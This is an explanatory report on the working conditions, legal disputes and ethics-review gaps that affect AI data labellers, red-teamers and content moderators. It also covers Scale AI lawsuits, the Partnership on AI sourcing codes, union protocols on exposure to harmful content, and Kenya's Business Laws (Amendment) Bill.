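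Language gives companies an honest reason to hire abroad. A model that refuses a request in English may answer it in Swahili, and a tester who grew up speaking Swahili will find the fault sooner than an American with a translation program. It would be more suspicious than hiring Kenyans for their Swahili if a company hired them to test English answers without the protections it gives American testers, because that arrangement would have to change if Kenya enforced American standards.

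### Scale AI and its two platforms

Scale AI, the San Francisco company that owns Remotasks, also runs Outlier, a platform that recruits people to write prompts and rate chatbots' answers. Scale AI's clients include OpenAI and Microsoft, and Meta invested about $14 billion in the company in 2025. In October 2025, Rojas reported in the AFP article *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* that Outlier was advertising work for experts in biology, Malay and computer coding at $30 to $50 an hour. Remotasks paid about one US cent for tasks that could take several hours.

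Scale told Rojas that its hourly rates are at least the minimum wage in every country where it operates. A cent for several hours' work cannot meet any minimum wage, so either the figure describes unusually bad tasks or Scale's statement is wrong about some of its workers. Scale's promise also guarantees little to workers in Kenya, which has no universal minimum wage. Other clients also defend their pay by saying it meets local standards.

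The American lawsuits began in December 2024, when a former worker, Steve McKinney, sued Scale over pay and employment status. Within weeks a group of Outlier workers sued over psychological harm. *Tasked with Troubling Content*, an article by Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises employers, summarises their case in the federal court for northern California, *Schuster v. Scale AI*. The workers say they had to write and monitor material about suicidal thoughts, sexual predators, child sexual assault and extreme violence. Some describe hours-long conversations in which they had to concentrate on every follow-up question the chatbot asked about a disturbing scenario.

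They say the work gave them post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety. They also claim moral injury and "institutional betrayal", meaning the harm done when an employer fails to prevent or respond properly to something very distressing. Their legal claims are for negligence and breach of California's unfair competition law. No ruling on these claims appears to be public, so they remain allegations.

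Scale would not comment on the lawsuits, but it acknowledged to Rojas that some of its work involves sensitive content. It said it always warns workers in advance, lets them stop a task at any time, and provides mental health resources and an anonymous hotline. The *Schuster* workers say the warnings, support and safeguards were insufficient. Both accounts could be partly true, because a warning that a task contains sensitive content doesn't prepare someone for an afternoon of conversation about child abuse.

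A right to stop is also worth less if workers lose money by using it. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), McKinney alleged that Scale promised $25 to $40 an hour, then used an algorithm to cut or refuse payment when a project ran over its time limit. If that is accurate, a red-teamer who paused to recover from an exchange could lose pay. Scale could respond by using its records to show how much people who abandoned disturbing tasks earned in the following weeks and whether they received as many new tasks as before.

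McKinney's case has ended in a settlement, though a judge may still have to approve it. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, by a law firm that represents employees, reports that the court in San Francisco has given preliminary approval to a $12.5 million fund. Scale denied liability. The dispute turned on a Californian test that presumes a worker is an employee unless the company proves all of the following:

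- The worker is free from the company's control.
- The work lies outside the company's usual business.
- The worker runs an independent business of the same kind.

The second condition is especially hard for Scale to meet because its business is selling people's judgements about data. On control, McKinney alleged that Scale's software took periodic screenshots of workers' computers. The settlement covers both labellers and red-teamers, but it concerns wages and hours, so it does not resolve whether writing disturbing prompts injured anyone.

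The fund is only for people who lived in California at some time between December 2020 and February 2026 while they worked for Scale. It excludes the British worker whose unpaid training hours AlgorithmWatch described, who had answered an advertisement for Outlier from his home in Brighton. It also excludes labellers in Nairobi, who say Remotasks suddenly cut them off in March 2024 without paying what it owed. Scale said it had closed their accounts because they had broken its rules, and that it had paid for all completed tasks. In October 2025, the Data Labelers Association was still considering whether to sue. People who did similar work for the same Californian company therefore have very different chances of recovering unpaid wages, depending on where they live.

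American enforcement has been uneven too, and private lawyers have so far obtained more from Scale than the federal government has. Gazetteer SF reported that the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of the company in May 2025. On the same day, a New York worker, Chloe Agape, filed another suit accusing Scale of wage theft.

### Playing the wrongdoer

Labellers and moderators suffer mainly from what they see. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red-teaming adds another danger because the tester takes part. The tester adopts the role of a malicious user, imagines what harm the model could do, draws that harm out, documents it and begins again. They call this "interactional labor". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

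1. A red-teamer helps to create harmful material, whereas a moderator only reviews it.
2. Taking part in harm can cause lasting guilt and trauma beyond the effects of witnessing it.
3. People react this way even when the victim is simulated and they know it.
4. Red-teamers therefore risk moral injury, although they know they are talking to a machine.

For the second step, Pendse and colleagues rely on studies of American veterans. Those who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than those who had not, even after researchers adjusted for exposure to violence, which separates doing harm from seeing it. Slaughterhouse workers also have high rates of depression, anxiety and intrusive thoughts. But both groups had killed real people or animals, whereas a red-teamer who has talked a chatbot into describing a murder has harmed nobody.

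The third step has to bridge that gap and depends heavily on one experiment. In a study published in 1963, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks when he answered questions wrongly. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that. Slater and colleagues later repeated the study with a computer-generated woman. Participants knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress and anxiety.

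Participants who could communicate with the woman only through text showed less stress, though it was still measurable. This version of the experiment is the closest to red-teaming a chatbot, since most chatbot conversations are also in text. Stress during an experiment is also not the same as an illness that lasts for months. The experiment makes the third step plausible but cannot show how many red-teamers fall ill.

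Pendse and colleagues also compare parts of the job with the work of actors, who play villains; therapists, who reflect on their own part in possible harm; war photographers, who document suffering; and content moderators, who repeatedly review disturbing material. They do this chiefly to find protective habits that red-teamers could borrow. The comparisons are less useful for proving that red-teaming causes moral injury, since an actor can play murderers for a whole career without feeling guilty of murder. A red-teamer who writes a racist prompt so that engineers can block the answer may also feel that she has acted on her values, which would make moral injury less likely.

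That defence works only if the red-teamer can see her work do some good. Red-teamers often have to keep their findings secret, and a contractor may never learn whether anyone fixed the fault she found. Actors, by contrast, finish a performance among colleagues and an audience who know it was a play.

Red-teaming may be easier to bear than moderation in one respect, because testers choose the topic of the next prompt, at least within the assignment, and can guess what is coming. Fasica Gebrekidan had no such warning when she opened a live video on Facebook and saw a killing. But testers have to read every reply closely enough to respond to it, while moderators could sometimes skim.

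Researchers could test the main claim fairly directly. They could randomly assign volunteers either to coax moderately unpleasant answers out of a model or to read and label the resulting transcripts, then track both groups' sleep and mood for several months. If the writers fared worse, it would be because they had taken part in the conversations, since both groups would have seen the same words.

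### What red-teamers have reported

Some red-teamers have described such effects themselves. Evan Selinger, a philosopher, and Brenda Leong, a lawyer, wrote in the Boston Globe in January 2024 that the work "takes a deep emotional toll". An interview study by Zhang and colleagues, as summarised by Pendse and colleagues, found moral injury, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance (constant alertness to danger). The argument about taking part would predict these symptoms, but many of them are also common among content moderators, so they could come from exposure alone.

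Anthropic's 2022 study had more favourable results. Its crowdworkers completed several measures of wellbeing and reported feeling positive about the task. This evidence is useful because the company surveyed a large group, whereas journalists and lawyers usually hear from people with complaints. But crowdworkers who dislike a task can usually pick another, so those who stay are probably the ones who can tolerate it. People may also hesitate to complain to the company that pays them, and questions about mood asked close to the time of the task would miss symptoms that build up over months.

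The two sets of results are compatible if most people cope well with short, optional tasks while a minority become ill after long or compulsory ones. Even a small minority would justify safeguards, and developers seem to accept this. OpenAI's account of its work with outside red-teamers recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent.

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) examines how red-teaming works inside organisations in China. It draws on interviews with 17 people, including staff testers, outsourced testers, engineers, university researchers and a product manager. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Most companies offered no formal psychological support. One outsourced tester said, "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health".

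One team in the study tested for AI-generated pornography. A 27-year-old woman at an e-commerce company said that most of the team's red-teamers were men when she joined. The man who introduced her to the job had resigned before she started, and he said that looking at the material had affected his sex life. A manager also thought the work was bad for men's health. Managers moved men off the work and women onto it until only women were doing it. They regarded women as more "stable" and less likely to leave.

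Nearly everything about this team comes from that one woman, and only two of the 17 interviewees were women. Ren and colleagues write that red-teaming often falls to students, recent graduates and women. Their interviews support the claim about junior people better than the claim about women. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. The woman's account does not show how common the practice is. But if it is accurate, her managers knew the work could do harm and responded by giving it to people they thought less likely to quit. Clients who move distressing work to a country with high unemployment also benefit from workers' reluctance to quit, even if they never think of it that way.

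Managers could also make the work seem pointless. Eleven interviewees said that red-teaming began only after the software had been built, when fixing a serious fault would be expensive. Two outsourced testers said their bosses had hinted, or told them outright, that the defending engineers should win. A tester in this position may spend days producing harmful output and then learn that nobody wants her findings. She then loses the justification that might have protected her from moral injury, although Ren and colleagues did not measure whether testers felt worse when managers ignored their warnings.

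Not everyone in the study faced disturbing content. Some looked for security flaws, and one checked whether a government chatbot would repeat any of 4,000 to 5,000 banned terms. Any count of the "red-teamers" in a country would mix such jobs with the kind described in *Schuster*, so it would be a poor measure of how many people are at risk.

### The same conditions in the United States

If American companies treat American data workers as badly as Kenyan ones, the treatment may be exploitation (taking unfair advantage of people with few alternatives) but not ethics dumping. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* allows a partial test of whether they do. For that study, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which belongs to the Communications Workers of America, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. They conclude that the poor conditions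 found in poorer countries are also widespread in the United States, and that the AI industry is driving "a race to the bottom" everywhere.

The median worker in the survey earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. About two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent were paid for this time. A worker with the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would earn about $11.75 an hour overall. Eighty-six per cent of the workers worried about meeting their financial responsibilities.

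Several of these problems closely resemble those in Nairobi, where Sama's staff also waited without pay between projects and signed agreements not to talk about their work. Health cover was arguably worse in the United States. Only 23 per cent of the Americans had insurance from their employer, whereas Sama said it insured its moderators, though with a low limit on outpatient treatment. A quarter of the Americans relied on public assistance, mostly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

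American workers who complain can also lose their jobs. In September 2025 almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic, a contractor that helps train Google's Gemini models, after several had complained about pay and conditions. Google told Rojas that GlobalLogic was responsible for employment conditions "as the employer". Meta has made much the same argument about Sama in the Kenyan courts, so companies use this defence in both richer and poorer countries.

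The two groups differ most in pay. The American median was about ten times what Sama's agents took home on the OpenAI contract. Even if prices in Nairobi were only a third of American prices, the American wage would buy roughly three times as much. Anthropic has an unusual rule for its suppliers. It told Rojas that labellers must earn at least $16 an hour, and mentioned no lower rate for poorer countries. If the rule applies everywhere, a Kenyan working on Anthropic's models should earn more than the typical American in the survey. Anthropic could show that it does by publishing what its contractors pay in each country.

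A union and a campaign group ran the survey, and people with grievances may have been more willing to answer. Even a random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of up to eight percentage points. The survey also covers data workers in general, including people who rate search results. It cannot show whether American red-teamers get better warnings or counselling than red-teamers abroad.

Article 14 of the TRUST Code is about what a country accepts, which can differ from what happens there. Californian law presumes that workers like McKinney are employees, and Scale paid to settle a claim that it had broken that law. Facebook had to promise its American moderators weekly sessions with a licensed professional. Companies may have treated American workers badly, but some of those workers could object in court. Where workers at home have such a remedy, a client that relies on its absence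 abroad may still be dumping, even if the daily work looks the same in both places.

The dumping charge is much weaker for conditions that American law permits. Nobody has shown that a company breaks American rules by leaving genuine freelancers without health insurance or letting them wait unpaid for the next task. A client that treats Kenyan freelancers the same way may be exploiting people in both countries, but better enforcement of American standards in Kenya would not help the Kenyans.

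### What automation has left to people

Developers can automate much of a red-team exchange. One model writes hundreds of attacks, the model under test answers them, and a third model, the grader, scores each answer against written rules. The attacking model then produces variations on the attacks that worked. This can continue all night without anyone reading the exchanges. The grader can be a classifier of the kind that OpenAI trained with human labels.

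It is unclear how far such systems had replaced paid testers by late 2026. Ren and colleagues asked 15 red-teamers about automated tools. Eleven had high hopes for them but did not rely on those available, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. These answers date from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved so much since then that the answers are weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. Even then, one tester was using ChatGPT to turn a single piece of misinformation into many versions, and his whole team soon adopted the method.

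Companies still paid large numbers of people for other kinds of judgement. Citing an internal document, Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. They rate and criticise answers, and their employers forbid them to use AI to do it. Contractors said that colleagues were fired all the time for breaking this rule. The ban suggests that OpenAI still wanted something from people that it could not get from another model, but it does not show that the company still needed people to write attacks.

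Some of the remaining work pays very well. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes lawyers, bankers, programmers and journalists who earn up to $150 an hour, and sometimes more, through Outlier, Mercor and similar platforms. As models improve, it takes someone who knows chemistry or law to find their mistakes in those subjects. This may pull part of the work back to richer countries, where more people have formal qualifications. Scale has already reduced its operations in Kenya. The labellers who lost access to Remotasks there no longer have to do its worst tasks, but they also lost the income.

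Automating red-teaming probably won't spare the people who check the results from disturbing material. Suppose an automated tester makes a million attempts and the grader marks 1 per cent of the answers as harmful. If people check one in 20 of the marked answers, they will read only 500 texts, but if the grader is good, almost all of them will be disturbing. Fewer people would do the work, but each hour of it could be worse, as happened when OpenAI's engineers used a classifier to choose passages for labelling. Someone also has to train the grader on new kinds of harm before it can recognise them. One tester interviewed by Ren and colleagues called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because people must first label harmful material to build the tools that might protect them from it.

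Poor working conditions can also make the results less reliable. In the American survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87 per cent of respondents said they were regularly given tasks without adequate training. One contractor who had trained models for several companies told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. One saboteur among hundreds of raters may make little difference, but a developer that relies on a few people to check its graders has good reason to care how the firms it hires treat them, because their mistakes would affect every later test.

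## Ethics review and voluntary sourcing codes

AI developers usually do not need approval from a research ethics committee to pay people to read violent text as training data, although a psychologist who pays people to read the same text in an experiment normally does. This is because the rules define research and its subjects in a way that leaves out most data work. Companies can instead adopt voluntary codes, which have changed some practices but cover harmful material unevenly. The evidence for the safeguards these codes recommend ranges from published studies to common sense.

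### When a worker is a human subject

In the United States, a federal regulation called the Common Rule determines which studies an ethics committee must review. It binds only institutions that accept federal money or have agreed to follow it, so a company that funds its own product can avoid it. Even at the institutions it binds, the rule covers only research, defined as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". Labelling data for a commercial filter often doesn't meet that definition.

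The people involved must also be human subjects. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, quote the definition. Leaving aside biological samples, a human subject is a living individual "about whom" an investigator conducting research does one of two things:

- obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person, and uses, studies or analyses it
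- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information.

Whether a worker counts as a human subject depends largely on whether the information researchers collect is about her. Suppose she labels a passage as a threat for a university project. The researchers interact with her and use her answer, but the answer is about the passage. On a strict reading of the definition, she is therefore not a human subject, regardless of how the passage affects her.

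Suppose a data labeller chooses the better of two chatbot answers. If the researchers use her choice only to train the model, it is mainly information about the answers. It becomes information about her if they study whether Kenyans and Americans prefer different answers. The line is hard to draw because a model trained on her choices also learns some of her preferences.

Finally, she fills in a questionnaire about her nightmares. Her answers are about her, so she is a human subject if the researchers analyse them to learn how such work affects people. If an outsourcing firm used the same questionnaire only to decide who needed a rest, it would not be doing research and the rule would not apply.

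A study can expose workers to thousands of violent passages without going before an ethics committee, but it would need review if it also surveyed them about how the passages made them feel. This gives researchers who want to avoid paperwork a reason not to survey workers.

Committees interpret the definition differently. Kaushik and colleagues quote guidance from Whittier College that interviews about things or policies may fall outside it, whereas Loyola University counts any project that interacts with people and leads to publication. They favour the narrower reading, and argue for it roughly as follows:

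1. Researchers label their own data in some studies, and crowdworkers do the same task in others.
2. The classification should depend on the task and not on who does it, so both are human subjects or both are members of the research team.
3. A researcher who labels her own data is not experimenting on herself. The labels come from her but are not about her.
4. If supplying such information made someone a subject, members of every research team would be subjects, which is absurd.
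5. Crowdworkers who label data are therefore additional research staff.

This is a good argument about classification, but it does not show that the workers are safe. A researcher who labels her own data can stop when she feels sick, while a labeller with a quota may not be able to. Kaushik and colleagues accept that people who are not research subjects can still be harmed, and they look to employment and workplace safety rules for protection. That protection is weakest where the rules are weak or employers ignore them.

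Dividing a study between two teams may let it avoid ethics review. One team collects text from crowdworkers, replaces their names with code numbers and publishes the data. A second team then uses the data to study the workers. Review may not be required for either team, because the first analysed nothing about the workers and the second never dealt with them. A single team doing both would need review. In one such case, researchers trained models on published datasets to predict which worker had written a text. In another project, crowdworkers provoked a chatbot into unsafe replies, and the resulting data could show which of them were good at writing abuse.

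Kaushik and colleagues propose extending the definition to researchers who release such data, and having committees consider related studies together so that nobody can avoid review by splitting a project in two. These changes would mostly protect workers' privacy, and would not require committee review of ordinary labelling of violent text.

### What AI papers disclose

In *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023) checked how often AI researchers report ethics review, pay and consent. They searched papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, for terms such as "annotator" and "Mechanical Turk", Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. In Springer's AI journals they searched only for Mechanical Turk. They read the matches and kept the 522 papers from 2018 to 2021 that had collected new data from crowdworkers. For comparison, they examined Springer's psychology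 papers and papers from CHI, a conference on how people use computers.

| Papers | Number | Mention ethics review | Mention pay | Mention consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2018–21 | 143 | 10% | 24% | 8% |
| ICLR, 2018–21 | 104 | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Springer AI journals, 2018–21 | 275 | 11% | 22% | 11% |
| All 522 AI papers | 522 | 9% | 20% | 8% |
| CHI, 2022 | 66 | 42% | 74% | 41% |
| Springer psychology, 2021 | 268 | 72% | 65% | 72% |

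Kaushik and colleagues cite an earlier count that found even less mention of ethics review. Of 703 crowdsourcing papers on language processing from 2015 to 2020, only 14 described a review or an exemption from one.

A project may have had ethics review even if its paper does not mention it, and many of these projects did not need review. Of the psychology papers, 95 per cent studied the workers themselves, compared with 15 per cent of the NeurIPS papers. That difference does not explain the whole gap in how often papers mention review. Among papers that studied workers' behaviour, 73 per cent in psychology mentioned it, compared with 45 per cent at NeurIPS and none of the nine at ICLR.

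Conferences can change what authors report by asking a precise question. In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist to ask authors for workers' estimated hourly wage, and the share of papers mentioning pay rose from 12 to 54 per cent in a year. The share mentioning ethics review barely changed, from 18 to 19 per cent. NeurIPS asked for approvals only "if applicable", so authors who thought their workers were not human subjects could skip the question. ICLR adopted a general code of ethics that year, and its share of papers mentioning pay stayed at 13 per cent.

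Hawkins worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, during the study. The AI papers also predate ChatGPT, so they cannot show what authors disclose in 2026. Published research is a small and unusually visible part of data work. A company that buys labels for a product does not write a paper about them, so no conference can ask what it paid.

### The Partnership on AI and DeepMind

*Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services* (2021), published by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI developers, advises clients of data work to demand openness about wages and ensure that workers' contracts guarantee a living wage, or at least the legal minimum. It also advises them to tell workers how they will use the results, avoid penalising anyone who refuses a task, and ask what support a contractor offers people who see graphic content.

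The advice drew on workshops in 2020 whose participants included an OpenAI policy employee and a Sama manager. It appeared in June 2021, five months before OpenAI began sending violent and sexual text to Sama's labellers. Taking part in the workshops did not bind either company, but neither could easily say that nobody had raised the subject.

The shorter *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022) followed. It has five rules: pay a local living wage, run a pilot, choose suitable workers, test the instructions and set up clear communication. To set a per-task rate, the client divides the hourly living wage by the number of tasks a worker can finish in an hour, counting time for instructions and checking. If the living wage is $3 and pilot workers finish 20 tasks an hour, each task should pay at least 15 cents. The five rules do not mention harmful content.

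Two drafts partly fill this gap. The *Transparency Template* (2024) counts red-teaming as data work and asks companies where their workers live, whether policies differ by location and how they support people exposed to traumatising content. The *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024) has clients ask whether workers can move to another project and who pays for wellness measures. Published answers would reveal much of what Perrigo could learn about Sama only from internal documents. But both drafts only ask questions, so a company could answer them all truthfully while offering its workers very little.

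DeepMind adopted the five rules across the company, and Jindal presents this as a model for other developers in *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at DeepMind*. DeepMind already reviewed projects that collected data from people, but according to the *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration*, it now first separates studies of people from data work. An ethics committee reviews the studies, and staff from five DeepMind teams, including its lawyers and ethics researchers, review the data work. Researchers may argue for exceptions to most of the rules, but not to paying a living wage or giving workers a way to contact them with problems.

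DeepMind also forbade its researchers to reject large batches of work without a reason. Platform workers can lose pay and receive lower ratings when their work is rejected. DeepMind pays for workers' time unless there is clear evidence of fraud, and uses only suppliers whose workers receive cash instead of vouchers. When a platform reveals only a worker's country, researchers use the national average living wage, which may be too low in an expensive city.

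These are real changes, but nobody has shown how much they helped workers. According to the *Reactions, Impact, and Next Steps* section of the case study, researchers found the process efficient, but its effect on workers is hard to assess. The section includes no comments from workers. Platform features and privacy restrictions also made regular contact with workers difficult. The reviewers work for the company that wants the data, so they are less independent than a proper ethics committee.

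DeepMind merged with Google's other main AI laboratory in 2023, and the case study cannot show what rules cover the far larger amount of data work behind the Gemini models. Google has separate wellness standards for content moderation, which as of April 2024 made suppliers "solely responsible" for ensuring that moderators had mental health support. OpenAI likewise left counselling in Nairobi to Sama.

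Other clients seem to have done less. CSR.dk's *The Supply Chain Risk You Didn’t Know About* reports that the Partnership on AI and BSR, a sustainable business network, found that good practice among companies was "still nascent".

Outside assessors may achieve more than a company's own code. Appen, an Australian data-work company, already had a code promising fair pay and attention to well-being when the Partnership on AI published its 2021 advice. Fairwork (2025) still gave Appen only 4 out of 10, even after the company had made 15 changes following Fairwork's involvement, such as expanding therapy for moderators and improving how it seeks consent to risky tasks.

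### The moderators' own protocols

UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* sets out eight protocols that an international alliance of moderators' unions published in 2025. UNI, a federation of service workers' unions, surveyed 206 moderators and interviewed more than 40 workers in six countries. About 81 per cent of those surveyed said their employer should do more for their mental health, although a union's survey may attract people with grievances.

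The protocols are much more specific about harmful material than the Partnership on AI's rules. They would limit exposure to the worst content to one hour a day and five hours a week, with no speed targets for that work. Therapists would be independent of the employer, and support would continue for at least 24 months after a contract ends. Confidentiality agreements could not cover health or working conditions. Migrants' work permits should not depend solely on one employer, a rule that would have helped the Ethiopian moderators whom Sama brought to Nairobi.

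TimesLIVE's *Big tech content moderators unite to tackle mental trauma* (2025) reports that Telus, a Canadian contractor, said it already complied, and that Meta said it audited its contractors' on-site support. Telus's claim is doubtful on at least the right to organise, because UNI Global Union cites press reports that the company dismissed moderators in Turkey who tried to form a union.

Teleperformance signed a global agreement with UNI in 2022, and its moderators in Colombia have since won a collective agreement. Such an agreement gives workers a union that can challenge the company if it breaks its promises. The global agreement has not prevented serious complaints, including those from moderators in Accra.

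The TRUST Code offers a useful comparison because it already applies to research in poorer countries:

| | TRUST Code | Partnership on AI | UNI Global Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Fair pay for local support staff, with no stated level | Local living wage, including time for instructions and training | Living wage that does not depend on speed bonuses |
| Consent | Procedures that produce real understanding | Explanation of how the client will use the results | Clear job adverts, examples at interview and a signed acknowledgement |
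| Care | Advance plans for risks to participants and researchers | No rule in the guidelines, but questions in the 2024 drafts | Exposure limits, independent therapists and 24 months of aftercare |
| Complaints | A procedure that participants can use | A way to raise concerns and contest rejected work | Elected safety committees and unions |
| Benefit | A plan to share benefits from biological materials and traditional knowledge | Nothing beyond pay | Nothing beyond pay and employment benefits |

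Neither of the codes for data work gives workers a share of the earnings from a model or includes an equivalent of Article 14 of the TRUST Code, which rules out studies that would be forbidden in the researcher's own country. A company could follow all five of the Partnership on AI's rules and still give its moderators in Nairobi much less care than those in Dublin. The union protocols partly make up for this by setting the same limits everywhere, so a client could not meet them only in Dublin.

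### Evidence for the main safeguards

Warnings about sensitive content are easy to provide, but practice varies widely. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, drew on interviews with 23 people who design crowdsourced tasks with such content. Sixteen worked in industry, and all but one lived in the United States. They shared no standard for warning workers. One thought an accurate task description was enough. Another used keywords such as "toxicity", and a third mentioned "sensitive or controversial material" without saying what it was. Others named the hate speech in the task and explained why it might distress people.

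Many designers believed that full warnings would come at the expense of good data. One saw signs of the opposite, with more short, vague answers when workers had not been adequately warned, but this is a single person's impression. The interviews show how designers warn people, but not whether warnings reduce distress. Qian, Suh and Yang (2025) went on to develop ideas for better warnings with task designers, crowdworkers and platform representatives in *Worker Discretion Advised*, but did not test them. Warnings are justified even without such a test, because people cannot agree to a risk they have not heard about.

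Workers also need to be able to refuse without losing money. One designer in *Locating Risk* told workers they could leave at any time without harm to themselves, but those who left early forfeited their pay. Two moderators told UNI that their software let them switch off the worst content, but when they did, they often received few or no tasks, and the company treated them as inactive and didn't pay them for that time. These are only three accounts of how the payment rules worked, but companies could easily check them against their records. The union recommends letting workers transfer without penalty, which would remove the loss, but there is no evidence on how many people would use this option or whether they would stay healthier.

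Limits on exposure have indirect support. The survey by Spence and colleagues linked more frequent exposure to greater distress, but it cannot show whether the limit should be one hour a day or three. The union alliance took the idea from emergency services, some of which rotate staff out of the most traumatic assignments.

A limit also spreads exposure among more people. If a client needs 40 hours of the worst material reviewed each week, one full-time moderator could do it all, but under the five-hour limit the client would need eight. This is clearly better if the fortieth hour does much more harm than the fifth. But if even a little exposure makes some people ill, the limit could lead to more cases of illness, though milder ones. Researchers could test this by following teams with different limits for a year or more.

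Blurring has more research behind it. *Locating Risk* cites studies of blurred images, greyscale and muted sound. But workplace rules can cancel the benefit. Moderators told UNI that they often turned blurring off because they had to see details to label an image precisely, and their measured performance fell if they left it on. A blurring tool that works in an experiment could therefore fail in an office with quotas. Abolishing speed targets for the worst material would make it more likely to work.

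The evidence for counselling depends on what the counsellor does. Qian and colleagues describe established psychotherapy for trauma as effective, but say crowdworkers can rarely get it. One moderator told UNI that the company's therapist only assessed whether people were fit to work. Such assessments are not treatment, so the research on trauma therapy does not support them. The argument for independent therapists is that workers who fear for their jobs may hide their symptoms from someone the employer controls. This is plausible, but UNI does not compare independent and company counsellors.

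UNI reports that complaints about mental health were half as common among moderators who felt adequately trained. Employers that train people well probably treat them better in other ways too, so training may explain only part of the difference. The protective habits that Pendse and colleagues borrow from other professions may also not work as well for red-teamers.

Care after the job ends is so far only a recommendation. The need is clear enough, because the Kenyan moderators whom Kanyanya assessed still had symptoms at least a year after leaving. But the alliance's figure of 24 months is a judgement about how long delayed trauma may take to appear. Researchers would have to stay in touch with workers after they leave to set a better figure, and a contractor that has lost the client has little reason to pay for that.

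## Labour and supply-chain law

A law could require counselling, exposure limits and aftercare, but it must specify who is responsible for them. The outsourcing firm is easy to sue locally but may have little money, while the client has the money but is usually abroad. Kenya's parliament is considering a bill that would make the outsourcing firm responsible for workers' claims. A new international convention and two European directives place duties on other parties, but each excludes many of the people who label harmful material.

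### The outsourcing clauses in Kenya's bill

Kenya's government printer published the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill on 11 November 2024, less than two months after the Court of Appeal refused to release Meta from the moderators' lawsuits. The bill would amend six laws, including ones on investment permits and counterfeit goods, and three of its clauses concern outsourced work. Mzalendo, a Kenyan group that monitors parliament, hosts the text on its site as *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024).

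Clause 10 treats an outsourcing firm's workers as employees, whether they work remotely or on site. It defines an employer as a person who has entered into a contract of service, together with that person's agents, foremen and managers. Clause 12 extends workplace safety law to remote locations, which could help people who label data at home. Clause 11, which matters most for lawsuits, would make an outsourcing firm responsible for any claim that a worker brings over her employment contract, and the firm could not defend itself by arguing that someone else benefited from the work.

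In *Kenya: the human cost of Big Tech's power*, Silva and Norigami of SOMO, a Dutch research group, conclude that workers could in future sue Sama but not Meta. Kenya's trade union federation also says the bill shields multinational companies, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *COTU demands withdrawal of Business Laws Bill, citing threat to workers' rights*. The bill may not go that far, because no clause forbids a claim against the client, and making one company responsible does not automatically release the others. Clause 11 also covers only claims about the contract of service, such as unpaid wages or unfair dismissal, so Motaung's allegations of forced labour and human trafficking arguably fall outside it.

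The clause would still let Meta argue that parliament had chosen the outsourcing firm as the responsible party and that judges should not add a second one. The moderators could reply that the bill keeps the existing law's reference to agents in the definition of an employer, which Justice Ongaya relied on in 2023 when he treated Sama as Meta's agent. Even if the moderators were right, they might spend more years arguing about whether Meta belonged in the case.

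Clause 11 would help workers in one way, because Sama could no longer avoid a claim by blaming Meta. Workers would benefit only while the outsourcing firm could pay their claims.

### The government's case for the bill

At a public meeting in December 2024, President William Ruto told a representative of Sama that lawsuits had nearly driven the company to move most of its operations to Uganda. "We have changed the law", he said, and promised that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". But parliament had not passed the bill, and clause 11 would make Sama easier to sue. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* reports a commercial lawyer's concern that the bill's strict liability could deter outsourcing firms from operating in Kenya. Any protection from lawsuits under clause 11 would go to the outsourcing firms' clients. Meta has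 denied advocating for the bill, according to Silva and Norigami.

Aaron Cheruiyot, the Senate majority leader and the bill's sponsor, said the bill came from changes that industry wanted and the trade ministry had collected, Kenyans.co.ke reports. He said the aim was to make Kenya more attractive to investors while keeping its labour laws, and that outsourcing employs thousands of people and could employ millions.

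Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, argued in June 2026 that the existing Employment Act makes it hard for companies to take on remote workers because it assumes a letter of appointment and a physical workplace (Capital News reported the speech). In the full debate, published in Mzalendo's *Hansard Summary* (2026), he described a young relative in Nairobi who works through the night for a company in the United States. His argument is a good reason to recognise remote workers as employees, as clause 10 does, but it does not support clause 11, since a remote worker can be an employee whether or not she can also sue the client.

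Neither politician seems to have estimated how many jobs depend on clause 11. Kuria Kimani, another government MP, told the Assembly that his committee would recommend requiring investors with official certificates to report how many people they had hired. These reports would show whether the promised jobs arrived, but not which clause had attracted them. Kimani also said that remote workers must have the same rights as other employees.

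Some of the bill's critics accept part of this case. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, agrees that the law needs updating for online work, but says the Senate's version protects companies at workers' expense (Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits*). Frida Mwangi, who chairs a gig workers' union, calls it "a good bill" that overlooks people employed by outsourcing firms.

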